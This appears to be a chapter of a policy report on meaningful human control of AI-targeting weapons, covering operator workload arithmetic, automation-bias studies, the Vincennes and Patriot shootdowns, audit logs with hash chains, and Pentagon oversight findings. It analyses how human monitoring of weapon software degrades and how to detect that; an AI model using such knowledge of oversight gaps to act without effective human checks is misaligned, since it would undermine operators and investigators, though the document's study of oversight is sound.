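A person who is formally in control may have no effect on what happens. One way to find out is to ask whether the drone would have fired anyway if the operator had thought the target was wrong, and whether the operator had a fair chance of thinking so. For that, an operator needs:

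- enough time to study the evidence before the last moment at which a refusal works;
- information about the target that does not all come from the software whose recommendation the operator is checking;
- an understanding of the software, including the kinds of object it tends to get wrong;
- authority to refuse, and a control that carries out the refusal;
- no penalty for refusing in good faith.

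More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. An operator who has ten minutes but sees only a box marked "launcher, 94%" can do no more than decide whether to trust the box. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets similar conditions for AI in general. In its medical example, a doctor who disputes a software diagnosis must be able to change it, and the system must then act on the doctor's version.

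Someone can be "in the loop" without meeting any of these conditions. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects to the phrase for this reason in *The End of the Loop*. He argues that it sets no minimum standard for the quality of a person's involvement and encourages policymakers to add a human to a process without asking what that human can do there.

Penalties for an operator's decisions are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in a system's design. If an operator refuses a strike on a real launcher and it then shells a village, investigators will ask why. An operator who approves a bad recommendation can at least blame the software. A rule like the one in the September counter-drone memo, which requires a signed explanation for a refusal, would make approval the easier choice for an operator.

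### How many drones can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. The estimate, called fan-out, is:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 15 seconds of attention (its interaction time). During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can manage, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. If the operator also needs five seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to 4. If bad weather then halves the neglect time, the fan-out falls to 2.5.

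The fan-out formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Humans and Autonomy*, point out that such measures help only if supervisors can schedule their attention, which the uncertainty of combat often prevents. Fan-out is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many drones one person can supervise than to a safe number.

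Approving attacks also takes more thought than keeping drones on course. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones and each sends a request every four minutes, so that a request arrives every 20 seconds on average. An operator who spends the full 20 seconds on each has no time for anything else, such as listening to the radio or finding out whether the road has reopened to civilians.

Requests do not arrive evenly, so they can queue even when the operator spends only 15 seconds on each and has time to spare on average. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator opens a request as ρs / [2(1 − ρ)], where s is the time per decision and ρ is the share of the time that the operator is busy. Here s is 15 seconds and ρ is 0.75, so the average wait is 22.5 seconds, which is longer than the whole 20-second veto period in version 2.

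### Attention, trust and skill

This arithmetic treats the operator as equally alert all day. People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch, often within the first half hour, which psychologists call vigilance decline. The operator of version 2 has this kind of job, because they only need to act when the software makes a mistake. Giving that operator fewer drones would shorten the queue but might make the job more boring.

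Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, for example by approving a shot at a lorry carrying pipes that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by waiting for a box to appear around a launcher that is already in plain view on the screen.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system that is more reliable than their own judgment. An operator who has just seen the software flag three harmless lorries may dismiss the fourth picture it flags, even though that one shows a real launcher. Telling crews to distrust the machine is therefore a poor way to correct automation bias, because it may only replace it with algorithm aversion.

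Operators also lose skills they stop using. If a commander switches the drones back from version 3 to version 1, the army needs people who can still recognise a launcher in a poor picture without help.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how far people rely on advice in a military task. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

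After most answers, an adviser offered an identification, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Switching also varied with skill at the task, from 18% among participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly to more than 25% among those who got every one wrong. Switching was often the right choice because the advice was often right, so these rates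 measure reliance on the AI rather than error.

A later paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring error. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates from the researchers' statistical model are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

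The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure deserves less weight because it probably includes many trials in which participants had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 516. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind.

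West Point's training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, as the researchers suggest, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022. They scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77%. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, so skill alone probably does not explain it.

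Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. A commander would want supervisors to respond to test evidence this way. But if officials describe a system as well tested on the basis of 300 passes by the same ten lorries, they may mislead their best-trained officers the most.

Earlier surveys of American military personnel by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found some groups open to AI but conservative about its proper use and oversight. The aircraft task measured behaviour rather than attitudes, but its participants did not spend hours at a console or face any consequences, and its design could not detect errors of omission. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas crews of a fielded weapon would see far fewer errors and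 would have months to grow to trust it.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and warplanes. A crew member detected an identification code used by Iranian F-14s and announced that the contact was an F-14. The code may have come from a different aircraft, because the equipment's search area followed the airliner only if an operator moved it by hand. Flight 655 had been transmitting the correct civilian code, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

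One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the F-14 label. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. Near the end of that time, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but it was climbing. Rogers ordered the crew to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

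Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that the sensor data were accurate and that the system performed as designed. He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and placed the main responsibility on Iran. His review was published with the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

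Crowe recommended changing the displays so that the captain could separate crucial information from the rest and see on the large screen whether a contact was ascending or descending. He also wanted a senior member of the team to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. The Pentagon planned psychological tests for Aegis operators and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

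Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the result. In Crowe's account, however, Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. The crew seem to have misread accurate data under stress rather than rejected it. Greater trust in the machine would not have helped a sailor who believed he was reporting what it showed.

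A better display might not have saved the airliner either. The ship had first labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat it as a threat even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. After the attack on the frigate USS Stark, the Navy had told commanders that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. If Crowe was right, the captain had full authority to refuse to fire, but the rule for uncertain cases had largely determined his decision.

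Crowe had a stake in the review, however, because he had given the public the first account of the shootdown. He had said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. His claim that the crew's mistakes made little difference is plausible for the F-14 label but less convincing for the false report of a descent, which came just as Rogers was deciding whether to fire.

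### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The system itself had misclassified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

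A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found several causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars, so crews could not easily check what they saw against another source. The operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

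The task force thought this procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. The task force recommended more operator oversight and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

Training had also narrowed the operators' skills. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Giving such a crew more manual control would not have been enough. John Hawley, a psychologist who first encountered Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

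Crews had reasons to accept automatic fire. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile. They compare thousands of possible deaths from a missile that gets through with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. With 1,000 and ten deaths, the earlier formula for firing by default would favour a launch whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded about 1%. The comparison treats further checking as impossible, but better links to other radars could have allowed it.

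According to the Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly forces, which matches two aircraft among 11 engagements. Those two errors amount to about one per 20,000 allied flights. An operator who had watched 3,000 of those flights would have had roughly an 86% chance of seeing no wrong engagement, and would probably have concluded that the system could run unsupervised.

### How a good record weakens checking

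That operator's conclusion would have been reasonable given the evidence. Someone who has approved 500 correct recommendations has learned that checking rarely finds an error, and has had no practice catching one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

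Better software can therefore make the combination of person and machine worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of the patrol drones' recommendations are wrong at first and that operators catch 90% of these errors, so 0.5% of all recommendations lead to a wrong shot. A year later, a new release is wrong only 1% of the time, but operators have grown used to agreeing and catch only 40% of the errors, so 0.6% lead to a wrong shot. If operators still caught 60%, the figure would fall to 0.4%. An army that tested only the software would not know whether the new release had led to more wrong shots or fewer.

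Staged autonomy has a serious problem because success at one stage is the main argument for moving to the next, yet that success does not show whether the operators were checking the software. Suppose operators of version 1 approve 1,000 recommendations in a row and no shot goes wrong. They may have examined every picture and agreed with the software, or they may have stopped looking while the software happened to be right. The strike record and the low refusal rate would be the same in both cases. Only careful checking would be evidence that the operators could use the veto in version 2, where they have less time.

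Supporters of version 2 could also argue that an approval step in which nobody ever refuses only adds delay, and they might be right. If the operators have stopped checking, removing the step does little immediate harm, because the protection is already gone. But reviewers would then be treating a safeguard's failure as evidence that nobody needed it.

### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

The best-known allegation that people approved targets without really checking them concerns Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. Lavender is decision-support software, not an unmanned weapon. It uses databases of suspected combatants to help recommend targets, and people then decide whether to attack. Press reports said this decision took about 20 seconds per target, a figure the Israeli military called baseless.

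Kahn and colleagues partly support the Israeli account. Relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement. They mention this only in a footnote and say the wider controversy is beyond their study, so the footnote does not settle the dispute. An outside inquiry would need to know how long each decision took, what the approving officer could see and how often officers refused approval.

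The time spent on an approval means little unless we know who had already checked the target, as with the commander who had 90 seconds to authorise a strike. If commanders had set an accepted level of confidence in advance, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, they exercised much of the human judgment at that point. An officer who later approved each name could have been careful and still had little influence over who appeared on the list.

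Decision-support systems can give a supervisor as many decisions to approve as a group of drones can. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting system called Maven with 20 people and matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets stayed the same, each person would handle a hundred times as many. Commanders could use the staff this frees to check targets more carefully or to handle more of them, and in a war they are usually under pressure to handle more.

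### Remedies

Displays are the easiest thing to improve. An arrow showing that Flight 655 was climbing would have saved a sailor from having to work out the trend from changing numbers. For the patrol drones, a useful screen would show the picture before the software's label, the time left to refuse, and any evidence against the recommendation. It should leave out information the operator doesn't need. In simulated convoy missions at the Army Research Laboratory, a software agent suggested route changes to an operator supervising several vehicles. Barnes and colleagues report that short text explanations reduced misuse of the automation, but superfluous information made performance worse.

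The laboratory also studied software agents as intermediate supervisors that monitor several vehicles and alert a human to problems. This gives one person fewer things to follow. But the operator never sees what the agent filters out, so errors of commission (acting wrongly) could become errors of omission (failing to act). Agents seem safer for monitoring navigation and fuel than for deciding which possible civilians to report.

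Forced justification makes the operator do some independent work. Before seeing the software's label, the operator might have to record what the vehicle is and which features show it. This fits research that Kahn and colleagues cite, in which the best designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. The army should require the same effort for an approval and a refusal, or operators will come to favour whichever is easier.

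If written justification adds 10 seconds to a 15-second decision, however, an operator of 12 drones who receives a request every 20 seconds will need 25 seconds to handle each one, and the backlog will keep growing. With six drones, the average wait would still be about 21 seconds. A force that requires written justification therefore also has to cap the operator's workload. Even without written justification, reducing the number of drones from 12 to six cuts the average wait from 22.5 seconds to 4.5.

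A cap is also the remedy commanders are most likely to abandon under pressure, because it limits how many drones they can use. It would be more reliable if the approving officials made it a condition of fielding and the software enforced it, for instance by holding each request until the operator had finished the previous one. Holding requests is enough in version 1, where a waiting drone does not fire, but in version 2 the software would also have to stop the countdown.

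Seeding false targets is the most direct way to counter operators' tendency to stop checking carefully when the software has a good record. Testers insert pictures of lorries that the software appears to have labelled as launchers, and count how many the operator rejects. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Seeding shows whether people are still looking, and it makes errors common enough to keep them looking. An operator who rejects all of 20 seeded lorries could still miss up to about 14% of such errors, by the same statistics as for clean trials, so one good week is only weak evidence of reliability.

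Seeding test pictures would be dangerous with live weapons unless engineers made it impossible for approving one to trigger a shot. It could also encourage aversion, because an operator who expects tricks may reject a real launcher. Testers should therefore mix in genuine launchers and score both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. It is probably safest to seed pictures in a simulator or during shadow running, and to add only a small number during real patrols.

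The West Point results give some support for training, but a little training may do harm. In the nine-country study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice more than people with almost none. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone over time, so this does not prove that a short course would increase reliance, but it is a reason to test crews after a course rather than assume that it worked. In training, crews need to see the particular mistakes that their current software release makes, with new examples after each update, and to practice regularly at identifying vehicles with the software switched off.

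## Audit logs and monitoring after fielding

Trainers can't show a crew the mistakes its current software makes unless somebody has recorded them. Investigators need the same records to reconstruct a strike, and commanders need them to notice when a weapon performs worse than it did in tests.

### What a log must hold

To reconstruct an engagement, an investigator needs at least eight kinds of entry:

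| Entry | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Software and model version | To run the same model again on the same images |
| Operating envelope | To check whether the target was inside the approved area, hours and target types |
| Sensor data | To see the object as the sensor recorded it, without the software's label |
| Candidate targets and confidence scores | To find out what else the software considered, including objects it rejected |
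| What the operator's screen displayed | To judge what the operator could have noticed |
| Each human input, with its time | To establish who ordered what, and how long they had to think |
| Status of the radio link | To tell a silent operator from a lost connection |
| Outcome | To compare the object the weapon hit with the one it was meant to hit |

The record of what the display showed is easy to overlook because the weapon can work without it. An investigator with only the radar data from USS Vincennes, for example, might have blamed the false report that the aircraft was descending on a careless sailor rather than a confusing display.

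The log should also record the candidates that the system rejected. If the patrol drones flag only vehicles that score 80% or more, a launcher that scores 79% never reaches the operator's screen, and reviewers can discover the miss only from the log.

### One shot in the valley

Suppose the brigade is flying version 2 of its patrol drones, which fire 20 seconds after sending a picture unless the operator vetoes the shot. One morning, a drone destroys a lorry. A shortened log might look like this, with times from separate clocks in the drone and the operator's console:

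| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 05:52:10.0 | Console | Commander activates version 2 (release 2.4, model 17) against rocket launchers in the valley, 06:00–10:00 |
| 07:14:05.2 | Drone 3 | Vehicle 31 in the valley: launcher 91%, lorry 8%, other 1%. Picture sent, countdown started, link good |
| 07:14:07.2 | Console | Picture 31 arrives, labelled "launcher 91%", behind pictures 29 and 30 |
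| 07:14:20.1 | Console | Operator opens picture 31 |
| 07:14:24.6 | Console | Operator presses veto |
| 07:14:25.2 | Drone 3 | Countdown ends without a veto; missile released |
| 07:14:25.6 | Drone 3 | Veto arrives |
| 07:14:40.2 | Drone 3 | Impact; picture saved |
| 11:05:00.0 | Analyst | Wreck identified as a lorry carrying pipes |

An investigator can learn from these nine lines that the vehicle was inside the approved area and hours, the software misidentified it, and the operator tried to stop the shot. Two earlier pictures were ahead of this one, so the operator opened it almost 13 seconds after it arrived and pressed the veto 4.5 seconds later. The veto fairly certainly reached the drone after the missile had launched, because the same clock timed both events. The investigator can also rerun model 17 on the saved picture, then edit out the pipes to see whether they caused the error.

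It is harder to tell whether the operator or the radio link was too slow. A veto normally takes one second to reach the drone, so the operator had to press by 07:14:24.2. The console's clock recorded the press 0.4 seconds after that. But if that clock was half a second ahead of the drone's, the operator pressed at 07:14:24.1, just in time, and the veto took 1.5 seconds to arrive.

The log does not record anyone's reasons. The operator may have vetoed the shot because they noticed the pipes, or because there was no time to study the picture. The first line also does not show why the commander activated version 2 in a valley with ordinary traffic. To learn these reasons, investigators would need the mission order, the test reports the commander had read, and interviews with both people.

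With version 1, the log would show that the operator approved the shot, and perhaps that the decision took four seconds. A skilled operator who recognised a launcher at once and a tired one who approved everything would leave the same entry. A camera that tracks eye movements could show whether the operator looked at the vehicle, but people can look straight at pipes and mistake them for rockets. Written reasons are better evidence of judgment, but they lose that value if operators start pasting in the same sentence every time.

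### Clocks, storage and drones that do not come back

An ordinary quartz clock may gain or lose about 20 millionths of a second every second. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions could be half a second apart after three and a half hours. If technicians last set the clocks on the drone and the console at 03:30, that gap would be enough to put the timing of the 07:14 veto in doubt.

Satellite navigation signals can keep the console's and drone's clocks closely synchronized, but an enemy can jam them. The console can instead request the drone's time and assume that the reply took half of the round trip. If messages take a second longer in one direction than in the other, the estimate is off by half a second. The log should therefore record when the clocks last agreed and how uncertain the comparison was.

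Limited storage restricts what the logs can keep. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes a second, or 2.7 terabytes over a four-hour patrol. Ordinary compression could reduce that to about 14 gigabytes, but it discards fine detail that the model may have used. An investigator who reran model 17 on a compressed copy might get a score of 84% instead of the original 91% and not know why.

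A reasonable compromise is to compress the video and save ten full-quality frames of each vehicle. The frames take about 62 megabytes per vehicle, so 1,000 vehicles need about 62 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The drones should also save frames of vehicles they did not flag, because otherwise nobody can count the launchers the drones missed.

The patrol drones return with their memory intact, but a loitering munition's memory is destroyed when it explodes. For the drone that hunted radars without a link to its crew, the only certain record would be the one from launch: the software version, the list of radars, the box and the 30-minute limit. A weapon that nobody can supervise during an attack may therefore also leave the least evidence of what happened. A hardened recorder could survive the explosion, but it adds weight and cost, and someone would have to recover it from enemy territory.

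A munition can preserve its record by transmitting it before impact. Under jamming, a link might carry only 10 kilobits a second. Ten full-quality frames would then take almost 14 hours to send, but a 200-byte summary with the time, position, target type and score would take 0.16 seconds, so the drone could repeat it several times in case some copies were lost. Transmitting can reveal the drone's position, however. If the commander orders radio silence for that reason, the record of any munition that strikes before the silence ends is lost.

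### How to tell if someone has changed the log

After a bad strike, someone may want to alter the record. Engineers can make this detectable with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single digit produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that produce the same one.

In a hash chain, the computer calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the hash before it:

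hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Suppose an officer deletes the operator's 07:14:24.6 veto from the console's log to make it look as though the operator raised no objection. The next entry's hash was computed partly from the deleted entry, so it no longer matches the log.

A careful forger could recalculate every later hash, because the hash function is public. To prevent this, the console has to send its latest hash at regular intervals to someone outside the unit, so that the forger would also have to change that person's copy. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes, so even a jammed link could probably carry one each minute. The outside copies also show whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone would not show.

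A hash chain preserves any errors in the original entries, such as the wrong time for an operator's veto if the console's clock was wrong. A unit could also claim to have lost the whole log, so an army should treat a missing log as an incident and investigate it separately.

### Looking for trends

Analysts can use logs from many patrols to spot changes that nobody would notice in one strike. Suppose that, over three months, the refusal rate among operators of version 1 falls from 5% to 1% and their typical decision time falls from nine seconds to four. To find out whether the model improved or the operators stopped checking, analysts can re-examine a random sample of the approved pictures without a time limit. If the sample includes lorries mistaken for targets, the refusal rate may have fallen because operators were missing the model's errors.

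A near miss is an event in which a small change would have caused a wrong engagement. Suppose the operators of version 2 correctly veto shots at 40 lorries in a month, but 12 of the vetoes arrive with less than two seconds left. The drones have not hit any lorries, so their strike record looks perfect. If jamming had delayed each veto by two seconds, the drones would have fired at those 12 lorries. These near misses are a good reason to lengthen the countdown or go back to version 1 before anyone dies.

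Monitoring can also detect changes in the surroundings. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that the military must continuously monitor AI after deployment in case new data harm its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. In the open valley, the drones flag an average of about 19 vehicles each morning. If the count varied only by chance, it would be between 10 and 28 on nearly every morning, so a count of 40 would suggest that something had changed, such as farmers bringing out harvesters.

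A fall in the count is harder to interpret. If the count stayed near ten for a week, the enemy might have found a tarpaulin that hides launchers from the model, or the launchers might have left. To tell which, analysts would have to look at the vehicles the drones did not flag.

### Retraining can spoil the evidence

Developers want the same records for retraining, because pictures of lorries that the drones wrongly flagged in real traffic are probably more useful than staged ones. But developers routinely crop images, correct labels and delete duplicates, while an investigator needs the original files and a list of everyone who has handled them. If a developer changes the label on vehicle 31 from "launcher" to "lorry", the training data improve, but the record no longer matches what the operator saw.

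The army can protect audit logs from alteration by giving developers copies and keeping the originals where nobody can edit them. It also has to archive every model it fields, or investigators cannot rerun a model after it has been replaced.

Developers also need to check the labels against what each vehicle really was, because the log establishes only whether the operator approved the shot. The easiest way to label the data is to treat every approval as proof of a launcher and every refusal as proof of something else. But if a tired operator approved a shot at a pipe lorry, the next model would learn to classify pipe lorries as launchers.

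Operators who expect to be disciplined also have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes that only they noticed, which can deprive developers of some of the most useful examples. Confidential reporting schemes in civil aviation give some protection to crews who report honest mistakes, and an army could do the same for near misses. It could hardly do so for a strike that killed a lorry driver, because the family and the courts have a strong claim to know who made the decision.

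The company that built the model also has a conflict of interest. Its engineers may be the best people to interpret the log, but they have the most to lose if the software was at fault. Investigators should therefore receive the original logs before the company starts work on its copies.

### American rules on records

Traceability, one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, requires staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. IBM's *防衛分野における「責任あるAI」原則の実装*, a Japanese-language guide to the principles, notes that this includes auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. IBM recommends fact sheets that name the people responsible for a model and give the date, purpose and result of each audit.

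The principle mostly concerns how developers made a system. A team could document a model's training perfectly and still have no record of what the system did at a given moment in the field. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would go further. It would require systems to record "target selection data and logic", and would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

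The word "logic" could be hard to apply. Nobody wrote the rule by which the drones' classifier scored the lorry at 91%, so in practice a log can keep at most the model, the image and the scores. Someone could use these to repeat the calculation, but they would not explain it. The clause may also leave out part of the human record. An operator's approval in version 1 is plausibly target selection data, but the two pictures in front of picture 31 are less obviously so.

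The repository might be the more useful of the two. The people planning the 2003 invasion of Iraq could have used such a repository to learn how poorly Patriot's system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed in exercises. But this would have depended on who had to report failures, how soon, and whether the planners could read the reports.

Neither clause was in the Senate bill that the committee largely followed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), which concentrated on monitoring instead. Before fielding a weapon, the Pentagon would need a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, much as Directive 3000.09 already requires. Approvals would last three years, after which reviewers would need evidence of how the weapon had performed since the original tests, and logs are the obvious source.

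The bill would keep the directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons, so these monitoring rules would probably not cover Patriot, even though its record in Iraq is one of the best arguments for monitoring. Under another exemption, the secretary of defense could field a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if he found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. To support that finding convincingly, he would need comparable logs from both kinds of weapon.

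### The GAO report of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. A central office issues guidance, and the military services and defence agencies apply it. GAO asked ten of these organisations about one AI project each. The projects' uses include identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance data and supporting tactical decisions.

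Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ. A careful team should expect to find some risks, so the four who had identified none may be the greater worry, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of ten officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. A team that does not know this during development is unlikely to have planned the storage, clocks and displays that monitoring needs. Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which encourage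 real-time monitoring. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the GAO review told NPR that a memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for faster adoption. GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably has more. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

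The central office looks weaker. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported projects, though the division does not directly supervise each project. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four organisations said they had difficulties in that time that more collaboration could have eased. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

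The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October, GAO told NPR. Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". That argument counts against slow committees but only weakly against logging, because software can do it while the drone flies.

### Who can read the log and stop the weapon

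Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for auditability in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that would also suit drones. A system scores 0 if no log of its individual actions survives. It scores 1 if the log survives and a body outside the unit that used the system can review it. The radar-hunting drone would score 0, and patrol drones whose logs only the brigade could read would score between 0 and 1.

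Militaries have good reasons to classify these logs, since an enemy could use them to learn how to fool the model. But secrecy also prevents the lorry driver's family from checking the army's account of the strike, and outsiders from knowing whether such strikes are rare. Cleared inspectors from outside the chain of command could read the full logs. The army could also publish totals, such as the number of wrong engagements and near misses, without revealing the model's weaknesses.

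At ten seconds per vehicle, an analyst would need almost three hours to go through the logs for 1,000 vehicles from one patrol. Most forces would have to rely on samples and automatic alerts, and would need enough analysts to follow them up.

A reviewer who finds a serious fault also needs the power to act on it. When a Patriot shot down the American F/A-18 in April 2003, the coalition already knew that another Patriot had shot down the British Tornado. A commander under rocket fire will not want to ground the patrol drones over one lorry, and may be right that grounding them would lead to more deaths.

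The army could settle part of this in advance. For example, it could order every unit to return to version 1 after any strike on the wrong vehicle, or after operators veto five strikes in a week with less than two seconds left. The drones would keep flying with an operator approving each shot, and the commander would need permission from outside the brigade to switch version 2 back on.

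## Peacetime programmes that add autonomy in steps

An army can decide in advance what its patrol drones must achieve to move from version 1 to version 2, and which failures will send them back. Peacetime is the best time to set such rules, because nobody is under fire and delaying a test rarely leads to deaths. But public accounts of the best-known American, Australian and South Korean programmes mostly give dates, quantities and firsts, and do not give a threshold that a system must pass before its software takes over more of a strike.

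### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. An agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, won and then beat an F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights (DARPA, 2020). The agent both manoeuvred and fired, but only in a simple one-on-one fight with forward guns, according to DefenseMirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). It also had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020).

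Nobody had to authorise the shots, since there was no real weapon. The 5–0 score is also weak evidence, because by the rule for clean trials, five wins are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 45%. That calculation assumes the fights were independent, and they may not have been, since the same pilot flew all five.

Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who ran the DARPA programme, said that the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", whoever won. DARPA was not trying to prove that the agent was ready for combat. Increasing trust is an odd aim for a test, because pilots who came to trust the software too much would also count as a success. DARPA's next step was more careful. According to DefenceTalk, it planned to test the algorithms on real aircraft and measure how far pilots trusted them.

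The main test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its computers could imitate other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and went on to head-on passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Neither aircraft fired a weapon. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

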